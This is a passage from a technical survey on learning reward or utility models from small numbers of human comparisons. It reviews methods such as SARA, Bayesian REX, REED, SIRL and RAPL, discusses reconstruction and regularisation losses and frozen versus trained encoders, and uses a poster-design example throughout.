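SARA aims to tolerate wrong answers. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a wrong answer produces a gradient that opposes what the model has learned, and the gradient is larger the more confident the model is in the correct answer. In SARA, a wrong answer only puts one atypical recording in a large set, and the encoder can learn to give that recording little weight.

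Rajaram and colleagues used sets of 100 to 500 human comparisons and reversed some of the answers at random. On one dataset for a hopping robot, SARA's average score fell from 84.7 to 82.9 with 20% of the answers reversed, while the score of a Bradley–Terry model with a similar architecture fell from 74.5 to 49.8. The results are noisy, since the Bradley–Terry model scored 86.3 with 10% reversed, but across six tasks and four error rates SARA beat it in 16 of 24 cases. Encoding whole sets of recordings seems to matter, because a version that contrasted individual recordings and then fitted a Bradley–Terry model did much worse on two datasets of mixed quality, though about as well on two that contained many expert recordings.

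With the original answers, the Bradley–Terry model beat SARA on three of the six tasks, and Rajaram and colleagues don't recommend replacing it when answers are reliable. SARA also discards the pairings, so it shares the main drawback of the "won or lost" classifiers. It measures similarity to one vector, which suits a person with a single ideal better than one who likes two very different styles. The contrastive loss trains the encoder only to separate winners from losers, so it protects unused features no better than the Bradley–Terry loss does. SARA could train its encoder from scratch because the robots' inputs had between 14 and 69 numbers. The method hasn't been tested on images with so few comparisons.

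## Adding reconstruction or other losses that preserve information

A second loss can discourage the encoder from discarding features that the choices don't depend on, by scoring it on a task that needs them. Reconstructing the original output is the most demanding such task, because every visible detail affects the loss.

### The joint objective

With n comparisons and N outputs, joint training with reconstruction minimises

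loss = (1/n) Σ −log σ(u(winner) − u(loser)) + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖x − d(φ(x))‖²

where the left sum runs over the comparisons and the right sum over the outputs. Both sums train the encoder φ. Only the comparisons train the preference head g, and only reconstruction trains the decoder d.

Reconstruction doesn't use judgements, so N can include posters that nobody has compared. These unlabelled posters affect utility only through the encoder, by helping to determine which features the embedding contains. The comparisons determine how each feature affects utility.

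Each training step usually takes one batch of comparisons and one batch of posters. A pass through 100,000 unlabelled posters in batches of 256 takes 391 steps. If every step also uses 64 comparisons, the model goes through a set of 300 comparisons about 83 times and could easily memorise them. To reduce this risk, one can train on reconstruction alone at first, or use comparisons only in every tenth step.

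A value of λ from one project rarely suits another, because the right value depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the squared error by 65,025. Summing the error over a 224 × 224 colour image instead of averaging it multiplies it by another 150,528.

### Two features and a one-number code

Suppose each poster has just two independent features. Background brightness has a variance of 100 and doesn't affect anyone's choice. Letter spacing has a variance of 1 and decides every choice. The encoder and decoder are linear, and the embedding is a single number.

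If that number is brightness, the decoder rebuilds brightness exactly and guesses the average spacing, so the squared error is 1. The head learns nothing about preferences and the Bradley–Terry loss stays at ln 2, or 0.693. If the number is spacing, the squared error is 100 and the Bradley–Terry loss can fall to almost 0. The joint loss is lower with spacing only if

100λ < 0.693 + λ, which means λ < 0.693/99 ≈ 0.007

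The preference loss can fall by at most ln 2, while the squared error rises by 99. Noisy choices make the possible fall smaller. If the poster with the better spacing wins only 73% of the time, the best possible Bradley–Terry loss is 0.582, so the loss can fall by at most 0.11 and λ must be below about 0.001.

The embedding could also mix the two features. If brightness supplies a share s of its variance, the squared error is 100 − 99s, which grows steadily as spacing replaces brightness. The preference loss falls slowly at first. With normally distributed features and error-free choices, an even mixture predicts 75% of choices correctly but lowers the loss by only about 0.19, out of a possible 0.69. A mixture therefore never beats the better of the two single-feature embeddings in this example.

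Adding a second number to the embedding removes the conflict, because the encoder can then keep both features, with no reconstruction error and almost no preference loss, for any λ above zero. The conflict can return with real images. A linear autoencoder with a 64-number embedding keeps the 64 directions in which the pixels vary most, so it drops spacing if spacing accounts for less of the variation than those directions do.

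Rescaling the features also helps. If we divide brightness and spacing by their standard deviations, losing either one adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so the comparisons determine which one the embedding keeps, whatever the value of λ. We can't do this directly with posters because no single pixel measures spacing, but we can give more weight to the pixels that contain lettering. Rupprecht and colleagues used a similar weighted pixel error to restore the ball in Pong.

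### Joint training or a frozen autoencoder

The usual alternative is to train the autoencoder on its own, freeze it and fit only the head. SIRL, a method that learns from people's judgements of which behaviours are similar, has such an autoencoder as a baseline. Reconstruction alone then determines the features. With a one-number embedding, the frozen autoencoder keeps brightness, so the head predicts 50% however many comparisons people make. Joint training with a small λ can preserve spacing.

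With a two-number embedding, the frozen autoencoder is the safer choice because its embedding contains both features and the head has only two weights to fit. However, spacing accounts for only 1% of the variance. By the earlier estimate for 500 comparisons, a ridge penalty of μ = 1 shrinks the weight on a direction that small to about half its proper value. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixes this. Joint training could instead scale up spacing within the embedding, but it would have to learn to do so from the comparisons, and the encoder would no longer be neutral between tastes for someone who later wants a different head.

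Reconstruction also protects against lost features better than against overfitting. If a decoder can rebuild every poster from its embedding, the embedding must distinguish all the training posters, so a flexible head can still memorise which ones won. No term in the joint loss depends on the utilities of the unlabelled posters. Reconstruction limits memorisation mainly when the embedding has few dimensions, because a direction that the encoder uses to record winners is then unavailable for rebuilding the image.

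### Preferences and four self-supervised losses on Atari

Brown and colleagues combined the two approaches in Bayesian REX, their method for Atari games, by training the encoder jointly and then freezing it. For each game, they ranked 12 recordings of partly trained agents by the true game score, so the 66 comparisons contained no human error. They masked the score and number of lives on the screen.

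The encoder turns four successive frames into 64 numbers. Besides the preference loss, it had four tasks:

- Inverse dynamics: predict the player's action from the embeddings of two successive moments.
- Forward dynamics: predict the next embedding from the current embedding and the action, repeated over five steps.
- Temporal distance: predict how many steps separate two moments in one recording.
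- Reconstruction: rebuild the frames with a variational autoencoder.

The tasks complement each other. For example, an encoder could do well at inverse dynamics by tracking only the player's own movements, but forward dynamics also requires it to track short-term changes elsewhere on the screen. Each task except the autoencoder had only a single layer on top of the embedding, to encourage features that a linear head could use. Brown and colleagues summed the five losses, using weights they chose by experiment.

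All the training frames came from the same 12 recordings, so this did not test the effect of extra unlabelled data. For most games, training used 60,000 pairs of short snippets, or about 900 for each of the 66 orderings.

After freezing the encoder, the researchers sampled linear heads from the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of weights given the comparisons. The sampler changes the current weights slightly, rescales them to length 1, and accepts or rejects the result according to how well it fits the 66 comparisons. Because the head is linear, testing any set of weights requires only 12 stored vectors of 64 numbers, one for each recording. Sampling 100,000 heads took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian methods for this problem train a new game-playing agent for every candidate, which took more than ten hours for a single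 sample.

They then trained an agent to maximise the average utility over the sampled heads. The table shows the agent's true game score, averaged over 30 plays, for different encoder losses.

| Game | Best recording | Preference loss only | Self-supervised losses only | Both, according to the ablation | Both, according to the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 | 180 | 5,870 | 5,505 |
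| Breakout | 32 | 390 | 360 | 393 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 | 0 | 135 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 674 | 606 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 391 | 961 | 1,119 |

The last two columns differ because of an error in the paper. Brown and colleagues also trained agents on the single most probable head, and the ablation gives each kind of agent the scores that the main results give the other. Separate evaluations in the paper agree with the main results on four games and with the ablation on Beam Rider.

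The swap affects the conclusion. According to the main results, using both kinds of loss beat the preference loss alone on four of five games, though only barely on Breakout and Enduro. According to the ablation's labels, it won on two. Under either reading, the extra losses helped a great deal on Beam Rider, and the preference loss alone was clearly better on Space Invaders. So a self-supervised loss can hurt performance, even with only 66 comparisons.

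The encoders trained without preferences did much worse on three games and about as well on the other two. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent scored zero. Training a 64-number embedding on four different tasks did not guarantee that a linear head could learn what mattered from 66 comparisons. Either the embedding lacked that information or it encoded it too weakly for the head to learn from so few comparisons.

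Brown and colleagues also ran the decoder on recordings to see what the embedding retained. In Space Invaders, the decoder reproduced the enemy ships but seemed to leave out the player's ship. They suspect that the embedding still contained the player's position, since inverse dynamics depends on it.

### The player that does nothing

Sampling many heads also gives a range for the utility of a new way of playing. Brown and colleagues used the 5th percentile over the sampled heads as a cautious lower bound and tested this bound on a player that never presses a button.

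In Beam Rider, the idle player scores 0 but survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The learned heads gave it a mean utility of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents, which had a real score of 2,587. The idle player averaged only about 0.001 utility per step, against 0.019 for the agent, but it lasted 34 times as long. The lower bound on its utility was −1,557, against 31.5 for the agent, because the heads assigned slightly different values to idle steps and the differences added up over 100,000 steps.

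The lower bound did not always work. In Seaquest the idle player had a mean of 2,472 and a lower bound of 843, while no agent's lower bound exceeded 26, because nearly all the sampled heads made the same error. Adding one recording of idle play, ranked last, cut the idle player's mean to −322 and its bound to −578. In Breakout the bound was too low, at −370 for an agent that scored 401, because no recording had scored above 32 and so the training data gave no evidence about such good play. Adding two more ranked recordings, one from that agent and one from an idle player, corrected this.

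A posterior over the head is therefore most useful for choosing what to ask about next. Neither sampling heads nor the Laplace approximation can reveal a feature missing from the embedding, so Brown and colleagues state that their bounds assume good features.

### Predicting what happens next

In robotics and games, an encoder can learn to predict what happens next, which takes less computation than reconstructing pixels. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) train an encoder to predict the embedding of a robot's next state from its current state and action. Their method, REED, does this on all the robot's recorded movements, labelled or not, then trains the same encoder and a linear head on the comparisons. The two kinds of training alternate, so the balance between them is set by the number of steps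 spent on each instead of by λ.

Like DINO, this training needs a safeguard against collapse, in which every state gets the same embedding. One version of REED trains the predicted embedding of the next state to match the real one, and restricts the gradients to prevent collapse. A contrastive version has to pick the real next state out of a batch, which is impossible if all embeddings are equal.

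They added REED to PEBBLE, which was also the baseline for ROVED. A simulated labeller with access to the true reward answered all the comparisons. The scores below are averages over ten runs. A score of 1 means the robot did as well during training as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | Matching REED, 50 | Contrastive REED, 50 | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
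| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The main results of the 2024 paper print 0.31 where its full results and an earlier workshop version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), have 0.83. The 2024 paper says that REED with 50 comparisons equals existing methods with 500. Among these three tasks, that is true only of four-legged walking, though the gains over PEBBLE with the same 50 comparisons are large on all three. The claim holds better when the robot learns from camera images. In that setting, contrastive REED scored 0.28 on two-legged walking with 50 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 0.11 with 500.

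A control experiment suggests that the choice of extra task matters. The encoder had to match altered copies of the same image instead of predicting the next state. With 50 comparisons, this left the score for two-legged walking from images unchanged at 0.06. With 1,000 comparisons, it raised the score from 0.11 to 0.46, still below REED's 0.61 to 0.68. A single image doesn't show how the legs are moving, so the encoder can match copies of it without representing much about movement.

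REED helped less on tasks where a robot arm manipulates objects. Successive states in these tasks are nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 across all recorded states, and the matching version collapsed. With 2,500 comparisons, the contrastive version raised the score for pressing a button from 0.37 to 0.49. But REED also changes the network to encode state and action separately before combining them, and that change alone raised the score to 0.58. On a second task, sweeping an object into a hole, the new network alone scored 0.33 with 2,500 comparisons, while the full method scored 0.21. The gains on the arm tasks therefore can't be attributed to the prediction task, but those on the two walking tasks can, because the new network alone brought no consistent benefit there.

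Too much training on the prediction task also hurt performance. The encoder overfitted to this task when the recorded movements were repetitive. On the hardest image-based task, Metcalf and colleagues trained on the prediction task only every fifth update to keep the preference predictions accurate. Choosing how often to train on it involves the same trade-off as choosing λ.

The more recent ROVED results also depended on an action-prediction loss, so they support using this kind of task. Neither loss can be used for posters, because posters have no next state.

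### Keeping a language model's ability to write

Training on comparisons can make a model's accurate probability estimates worse. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an obstacle. They first trained a language model to estimate the probability of each of 12 possible outcomes. On new layouts, its estimate of the chance of an accident was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then continued training it on comparisons in which a truthful simulated judge said which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened.

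Applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the model's own probabilities moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. An outcome can win comparisons by resembling what happened, even if it never happens itself. More comparisons didn't help, because the loss is lowest at these distorted probabilities. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that used the judge's exact rule put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. A penalty for moving away from the original model would at best have produced a compromise between the accurate and distorted probabilities.

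In that experiment the comparison loss acted directly on the probabilities. A utility model normally has a separate head, so the damage is less direct, but the shared encoder still changes. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language model's text output next to the new head and trained both on the same embedding:

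loss = (1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text loss

In its simplest form, the text loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the answers people chose, and it needs no extra data. The table shows the share of comparisons that each method predicted correctly, on new pairs from the training source and on two other collections of judgements about chatbot answers. All the models started from the same language model with 2 billion weights.

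| Training comparisons | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder, neural head | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Joint training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Joint training with text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder, neural head | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Joint training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
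| 400,000 | Joint training with text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The text loss helped most on the other two collections and with the smaller training set. On both collections, training on 40,000 comparisons with the text loss did better than training on 400,000 without it. On the same source, the frozen encoder gained nothing from ten times as much data, as one would expect if the embedding lacks something the choices depend on or encodes it in a form the head can't use.

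These results don't isolate the effect of preserving information. The text loss trains only on the chosen answers, so it also gives the model a second way to learn from the choices. A cleaner test would apply the loss to both answers, or to unrelated text. Even the smaller training set is more than a hundred times larger than 300 comparisons.

The encoder can also be trained to predict more about each output. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains two heads on a shared embedding, one with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other on several separate objectives. It reports that the Bradley–Terry head became harder to exploit and that the other head's scores improved. For posters, the separate objectives could be ratings of legibility, colour and layout, but people would have to supply those ratings.

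### Penalising departure from the frozen encoder

One can also start from a good pretrained encoder φ₀ and penalise moving away from it during training. The simplest version adds λ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² to the loss, averaged over any outputs, labelled or not. This needs no decoder, but unlike reconstruction it preserves only what φ₀ already contains, so it doesn't help with letter spacing if φ₀ ignores it.

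The embedding can still learn new features, but doing so increases the penalty. With a linear head w, giving good spacing an extra utility of 2 requires moving the embedding by at least 2/‖w‖. If ‖w‖ is 10, the minimum movement is 0.2, which adds a penalty of 0.04λ for each poster with good spacing. Doubling the head's weights cuts this penalty to a quarter, so the head should have its own penalty on large weights. Otherwise, training can shrink the embedding penalty to almost nothing by increasing those weights.

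*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, September 2026) compared several such penalties. In its method, ASK, a large vision-language model scores how alike two photographs are, for example by dog breed. Low-rank adapters then change CLIP until the similarities between its embeddings match those scores.

The main penalty applies to CLIP's predictions instead of its embeddings. For each training image, both the original and the adapted CLIP compute a probability for every category name in ImageNet, such as "golden retriever". The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, multiplied by 0.2. The adapted embedding can therefore change without increasing this penalty, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

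The table shows the results after training on dogs. Agreement is the rank correlation with the teacher's scores on new pairs. Retrieval measures how well the embedding finds images of the same breed, for breeds left out of training. The last column is CLIP's average accuracy on 12 standard recognition tests, with no further training.

| Penalty | Agreement with teacher | Retrieval | Recognition |
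|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before training | 0.281 | 22.1 | 61.8% |
| None | 0.796 | 59.4 | 56.7% |
| On category predictions | 0.794 | 60.2 | 62.3% |
| On the image embedding | 0.286 | 22.3 | 61.9% |

Without a penalty, CLIP learned the new task but lost 5 points on recognition. The penalty on predictions prevented that loss and barely reduced performance on the new task. The penalty on the embedding also preserved recognition, but it stopped CLIP from learning the new task at all. The embedding penalty had a weight of 1, and a smaller weight might have worked better. An older method with the same kind of embedding penalty raised CLIP's average retrieval score across five types of images only from 53.8 to 54.1, while the penalty on predictions, with the same kind of training targets, raised it to 71.7.

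Keeping the encoder frozen was a reasonable alternative here. Average agreement over five criteria, including breed, colour and pose, was 0.62 for a linear layer on the frozen embedding, 0.76 for a small neural network on the same embedding, and 0.82 for the adapters. The neural network had as many trainable weights as the adapters in the image encoder, so size alone doesn't explain the adapters' higher agreement.

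The penalty on predictions preserved only the information that category names depend on. Before training, CLIP's similarities had a correlation of 0.49 with the teacher's judgements of pose and viewpoint. Training on breed with the penalty lowered this correlation by 0.25. Training on randomly shuffled scores lowered it by 0.23, so the decline wasn't specific to breed. "Golden retriever" is the right name whichever way the dog faces, so the penalty doesn't increase when the embedding's representation of direction changes. These figures measure only the similarities between embeddings, so a suitable head might still be able to recover the pose.

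ASK learned from many thousands of similarity scores, not from people's choices, so its results don't show how strong a penalty should be with 300 comparisons. They do suggest that a penalty meant to preserve letter spacing in posters has to depend on letter spacing. Phrases such as "tightly spaced lettering" could replace the category names, but only if the original CLIP matches them to the right posters. If it doesn't, one can render posters with tight and loose spacing, as in the test for a single feature, and add the loss for distinguishing them to the Bradley–Terry loss. This needs no further judgements, and it trains the encoder to represent spacing even when few of the 300 choices depend on it.

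## Shaping the encoder with other human judgements before freezing it

Researchers can also train an encoder on human judgements that are easier to collect in bulk, or that depend less on one person's aims, than comparisons of outputs for the goal at hand. They then freeze the encoder and fit a head to a few of those comparisons. Bayesian REX also freezes its encoder before fitting the head, but it trains both on the same comparisons.

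### Similarity judgements and the triplet loss

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three robot trajectories and ask which two are most alike. In their example, a robot carries coffee, and its owner wants the mug close to the table on some days, in case it slips, and well above it on others. The preference changes, but height above the table always matters. Someone who calls two trajectories alike because both stay low reveals that height matters, but not whether low is good.

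Let p₁ and p₂ be the two similar trajectories, o the odd one out, and d the squared distance between two embeddings. The triplet loss for one answer is

loss = max(d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₁, o) + α, 0) + max(d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₂, o) + α, 0)

Each term is zero once the odd one out is farther away than the similar trajectory by at least the margin α. For example, with α = 1, d(p₁, p₂) = 0.5, d(p₁, o) = 1.2 and d(p₂, o) = 2, the terms are 0.3 and 0. A triplet that satisfies the margin has no further effect on training, unlike a comparison under the Bradley–Terry loss. An answer has three possible values, so it carries up to 1.58 bits, while a comparison carries at most 1.

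The triplet loss can preserve several features at once. With a linear encoder, it moves embeddings along the directions in which the three already differ, not just along a head's weight vector, so different triplets can strengthen different features. But if three posters differ only in letter spacing and the linear encoder does not respond to spacing, their embeddings are equal and the gradient is zero. The encoder can then learn spacing only from triplets whose posters also differ in other ways.

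### SIRL on two simulated robots

Bobu and colleagues began with simulated people, so they knew which features mattered. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid containing two obstacles and a laptop. Each trajectory is described by 19 numbers, which give nine positions and a final angle. The four features that matter are the distances to the three objects and the angle. In JacoRobot, an arm moves over a table, and each trajectory has 21 time steps of 97 numbers, or 2,037 inputs. The four features that matter are the hand's height above the table, whether it is upright, and its distances from a laptop and a person.

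A simulated person called two trajectories similar if their four feature values were closest, and always preferred the trajectory with the higher weighted sum of features. The encoder turned each trajectory into six numbers and learned from 100 to 1,000 similarity answers. Bobu and colleagues then drew 20 new sets of weights, as if 20 new people had arrived, and fitted a neural head for each from 10 to 190 comparisons. They compared SIRL with four other ways of preparing the same network:

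- training it as a variational autoencoder;
- training it on the comparisons of one simulated person who weighs all features equally;
- training it on the comparisons of 10 or 50 simulated people with different weights;
- leaving its weights random.

The preference-trained encoders received as many comparisons as SIRL received similarity answers. With 1,000 answers, SIRL predicted the new people's choices better than every alternative in both environments. A linear regression on its embedding also recovered the four true features with the smallest error. With only 100 answers, SIRL did well on GridRobot but was no better than guessing on JacoRobot. Starting from the autoencoder's weights helped on GridRobot but hurt on JacoRobot, where the autoencoder had to reconstruct 2,037 strongly correlated numbers.

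SIRL's encoder did best when it stayed frozen while the head was learning, whereas every other encoder did best when the new person's comparisons could change it too. This is probably because SIRL's six numbers already contained most of the relevant information, so further training on at most 190 comparisons mainly risked damaging them. The other embeddings lacked information that the comparisons could partly restore. Whether to freeze an encoder therefore depends on how much of the relevant information its embedding already contains.

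The random encoder often beat the encoders pretrained on preferences. Its reported scores come from the unfrozen version, so it was in effect trained jointly from scratch on at most 190 comparisons, which wouldn't work with images. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained encoders had learned features that merely correlated with the earlier choices, and that starting from these biased features is worse than starting from random ones. The same could happen to someone who reuses an encoder trained on a previous client's comparisons.

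### The study with ten people

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people, most with a technical background, to judge the simulated arm. The researchers removed the figure of a person from the scene, which left two features, distance from the table and from the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions, then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that makes it safer for the arm to stay high above the table, and made 100 comparisons. The researchers trained one encoder on all 1,000 similarity answers and a separate head for each participant on 70 of that person's comparisons. They tested each head on the other 30.

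SIRL's embedding was about twice as predictive of the two features as the random encoder's. It also predicted people's choices better on average (p = 0.025), but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. For each person, the researchers trained another encoder on only the other nine people's similarity answers. Accuracy hardly changed and was still higher than the random encoder's (p = 0.043). This is the most useful result for someone with many clients, because a new client needs to answer only comparisons, not similarity questions.

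The smaller effect has several possible causes. Some participants judged similarity differently when they rotated the view, and some struggled to weigh height against distance from the laptop. The researchers had also explained both features beforehand, and they admit they almost "engineered" the participants' idea of similarity. People without that explanation might focus on other features.

### Learning shared features from many people's comparisons

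Comparisons from many people can also train a shared encoder, despite SIRL's poor results with this approach. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) model person h's utility as w_h·φ(x), where φ is an encoder shared by everyone and w_h are that person's own weights. After training on many people, they freeze φ and fit only the weights for a new person. The method requires a record of who made each comparison.

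They also bound how far a fixed model's average loss on the training data can be from its true average loss over all people. For m people who make k comparisons in total, the main term of the bound is

√(2 ln(2/δ) · (W/k + B/m))

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. W is the average variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, and B is the variance between people's average losses. More comparisons from the same people shrink W/k but leave B/m unchanged. For a fixed budget, asking as many people as possible therefore gives the tightest bound.

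In SIRL's experiments, splitting the comparisons among 50 people usually worked no better than splitting them among 10, and on GridRobot it gave a worse embedding than random weights. With 1,000 comparisons, 50 people make only 20 each, and the model has to learn each person's tastes as well as the shared features. The bound for a fixed model leaves out that difficulty, so the two results are compatible. In experiments on language models, Barreto and colleagues found that their method's advantage over a single shared utility grew with the number of people and with how much they disagreed.

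### Aligning a robot's visual encoder

Representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL) spends all of one user's judgements on the encoder and fits no head. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, start from a small image network pretrained on ImageNet. They replace its last layer with a linear layer that outputs 32 numbers per video frame, and train only that layer:

1. The user ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst.
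2. RAPL assumes that the user sees the middle video, j, as more like the best one, i, than the worst one, k, is.
3. The distance d between two videos is the lowest total cost of matching their frames, a calculation known as optimal transport. Matching two frames costs more when their embeddings differ more.
4. Training maximises the probability σ(d(i, k) − d(i, j)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with negative distance as utility.
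5. With the encoder frozen, the utility of a new frame is minus the cost of matching it to a video of good behaviour.

These rankings express one user's goal, so the encoder need not suit someone with different tastes. SIRL's similarity questions try to avoid that limit.

In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL's robot succeeded in about 70% of attempts, the same as a robot trained on the true reward. None of the alternatives exceeded about 10%. One of them fitted a utility directly to the same 150 rankings. Even with 300 rankings, it remained far behind RAPL. RAPL's success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. In a simpler two-dimensional world, direct fitting was competitive with RAPL.

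Other baselines used the same frame matching with encoders that had not learned from the rankings, and their utilities barely correlated with the true reward. The rank correlation was −0.09 for the ImageNet network and 0.59 for RAPL, so frame matching alone doesn't explain RAPL's success. But RAPL also used ten expert demonstrations, which were not used to fit the direct utility model. A fairer test would train that model on the demonstrations too, for instance by adding comparisons in which they are preferred to ordinary videos.

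In both RAPL and the directly fitted model, only the last layer was trained. The experiment therefore compares two uses of the same frozen features and provides little evidence about training a whole encoder.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tested RAPL on a real robot arm with 20 human rankings per task. The user wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle, place a fork gently in a bowl, and hold a bag of crisps by its edges. RAPL used its learned utility to generate 200 artificial rankings, which then trained the robot. The table shows the share of 15 test arrangements in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

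| Task | Before training | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct utility, 20 | Direct utility, 60 | 100 human rankings, no utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Over the three tasks, RAPL averaged 67% and the direct utility 27% with the same 20 rankings, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With 60 rankings, the direct utility reached 50%. That is 17 points below RAPL, with a standard error of about 10, so the evidence that RAPL does better with a third of the rankings is weaker. Needing fewer rankings matters in practice, because Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 for one task.

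### Reward-free pretraining followed by preferences

A robot's encoder can learn from recordings that nobody has judged, then adapt to comparisons in two stages. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) pretrain on 5 million recorded steps per environment. One network, B, embeds each state of the robot. A second network, F, takes a state, an action and a task vector z. The product of F's output and B(s′) estimates how often the robot will later visit state s′ while pursuing task z, with less weight on visits further in the future. During pretraining, the robot also learns how to act for many task vectors.

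If the utility of a state is B(s)·z, then F's output times z estimates the total future utility of an action, so the robot can act once it has z. The first stage finds z by averaging B over each recorded segment and minimising the Bradley–Terry loss with both networks frozen. This is a linear head on a frozen embedding, with a few hundred weights at most. A pretraining loss gives every direction of the embedding the same average squared size, so no feature needs an unusually large weight just because it varies little.

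In the second stage, training on the comparisons updates B and z together. F and B also continue to train on the pretraining losses, which helps preserve what they learned about movement, and the robot's behaviour adapts too. The table gives average scores over four tasks per environment, with 2,000 comparisons from a simulated labeller. Higher scores are better.

| Environment | Best existing preference method | Frozen, z only | After fine-tuning |
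|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (running) | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker (two legs) | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped (four legs) | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass (maze) | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The paper reports 345 for the frozen version on Cheetah, but that version's four task scores average 424. The frozen version beat existing methods on the three locomotion environments, which means much of the benefit came from pretraining. Fine-tuning helped everywhere, but it also retrained F and the robot's behaviour, so one can't credit the whole gain to a better encoder.

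The frozen version failed on PointMass, where a point must reach a corner of a maze. Missing features explain at most part of that failure, because a frozen representation of the same type scored 399 with 10,000 true rewards in place of comparisons. Fine-tuning fixed most of the problem, but the score for the bottom-right corner stayed at 6. The recordings rarely included that corner, so both the pretraining and the comparisons contained little information about it.

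On Quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. In three smaller tests with 100 or 200 human comparisons, the method clearly beat the best rival in one, matched it in another and scored slightly lower in the third. In the two tests where a robot hand turns a pen, 55% and 60% of the human answers contradicted the true reward, so the scores on those tests are poor evidence that the method learned what people wanted. Yang and colleagues regard the quality of these answers as the main bottleneck.

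### When the extra judgements don't help

Training an encoder on similarity judgements can make it discard information that a later client cares about. If people group posters by subject and colour, the triplet loss pulls together posters that differ only in letter spacing, and no head can separate them afterwards.

The same thing can happen even when people notice spacing, if other differences are larger. Suppose brightness has a variance of 100 and spacing a variance of 1, as in the earlier autoencoder example, and people judge similarity by the total squared difference. Spacing then changes the answer in only one or two triplets out of a hundred. SIRL's simulated people didn't have this problem, because all four features that mattered for preferences also determined similarity.

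Tuning an encoder to match people on one kind of similarity may not make it match them on another. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tuned image encoders on judgements about meaning, such as which objects belong together. The tuning had very little effect on how well the encoders matched human judgements of small image patches, partly because it targeted later layers. An encoder that groups posters sensibly by subject may therefore still assess print quality poorly.

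Similarity also depends on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. People who also saw a picture of a deer chose the canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignored the deer chose the dog, grouping the two vehicles. Using the context image to reweight the embedding raised accuracy by up to 15%, and it helped even with encoders already tuned on human similarity judgements. A single fixed embedding can't fit judgements that change with context, so it is best to collect them in a setting close to the one where people will choose.

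Asking about features directly avoids some of this ambiguity. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people compare two outputs feature by feature and say which features decided their choice. If only spice level and colour decided between two mushrooms, swapping the values of the other features doesn't change the answer, so one comparison can produce extra training pairs without more human labels. This requires a list of features and a way to change each one separately, which rendered posters allow but photographs usually don't.

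SIRL's experiments don't show whether the time spent on similarity judgements would be better spent on direct comparisons, because no baseline replaced the 1,000 similarity answers with 1,000 more comparisons from the new person. The earlier √(d/n) rule gives a rough estimate. With six numbers per poster and 100 comparisons, the error is about √(6/100), or 0.24. A general embedding that varies mostly in 50 directions needs about 830 comparisons to match that. Collecting 1,000 similarity answers once and 100 comparisons per client therefore takes more answers than using the general embedding for one client (1,100 versus 830), but fewer for two (1,200 versus 1,660), provided that the six numbers contain everything both clients care about.

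Using an encoder already tuned on human judgements, such as DreamSim for image similarity or a large image-preference model, avoids the work of collecting those judgements and tuning the encoder. One should still test whether its embedding captures the features that matter, such as letter spacing, because the people who supplied the judgements may never have looked at them.

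## Experiments that compare frozen and trained encoders

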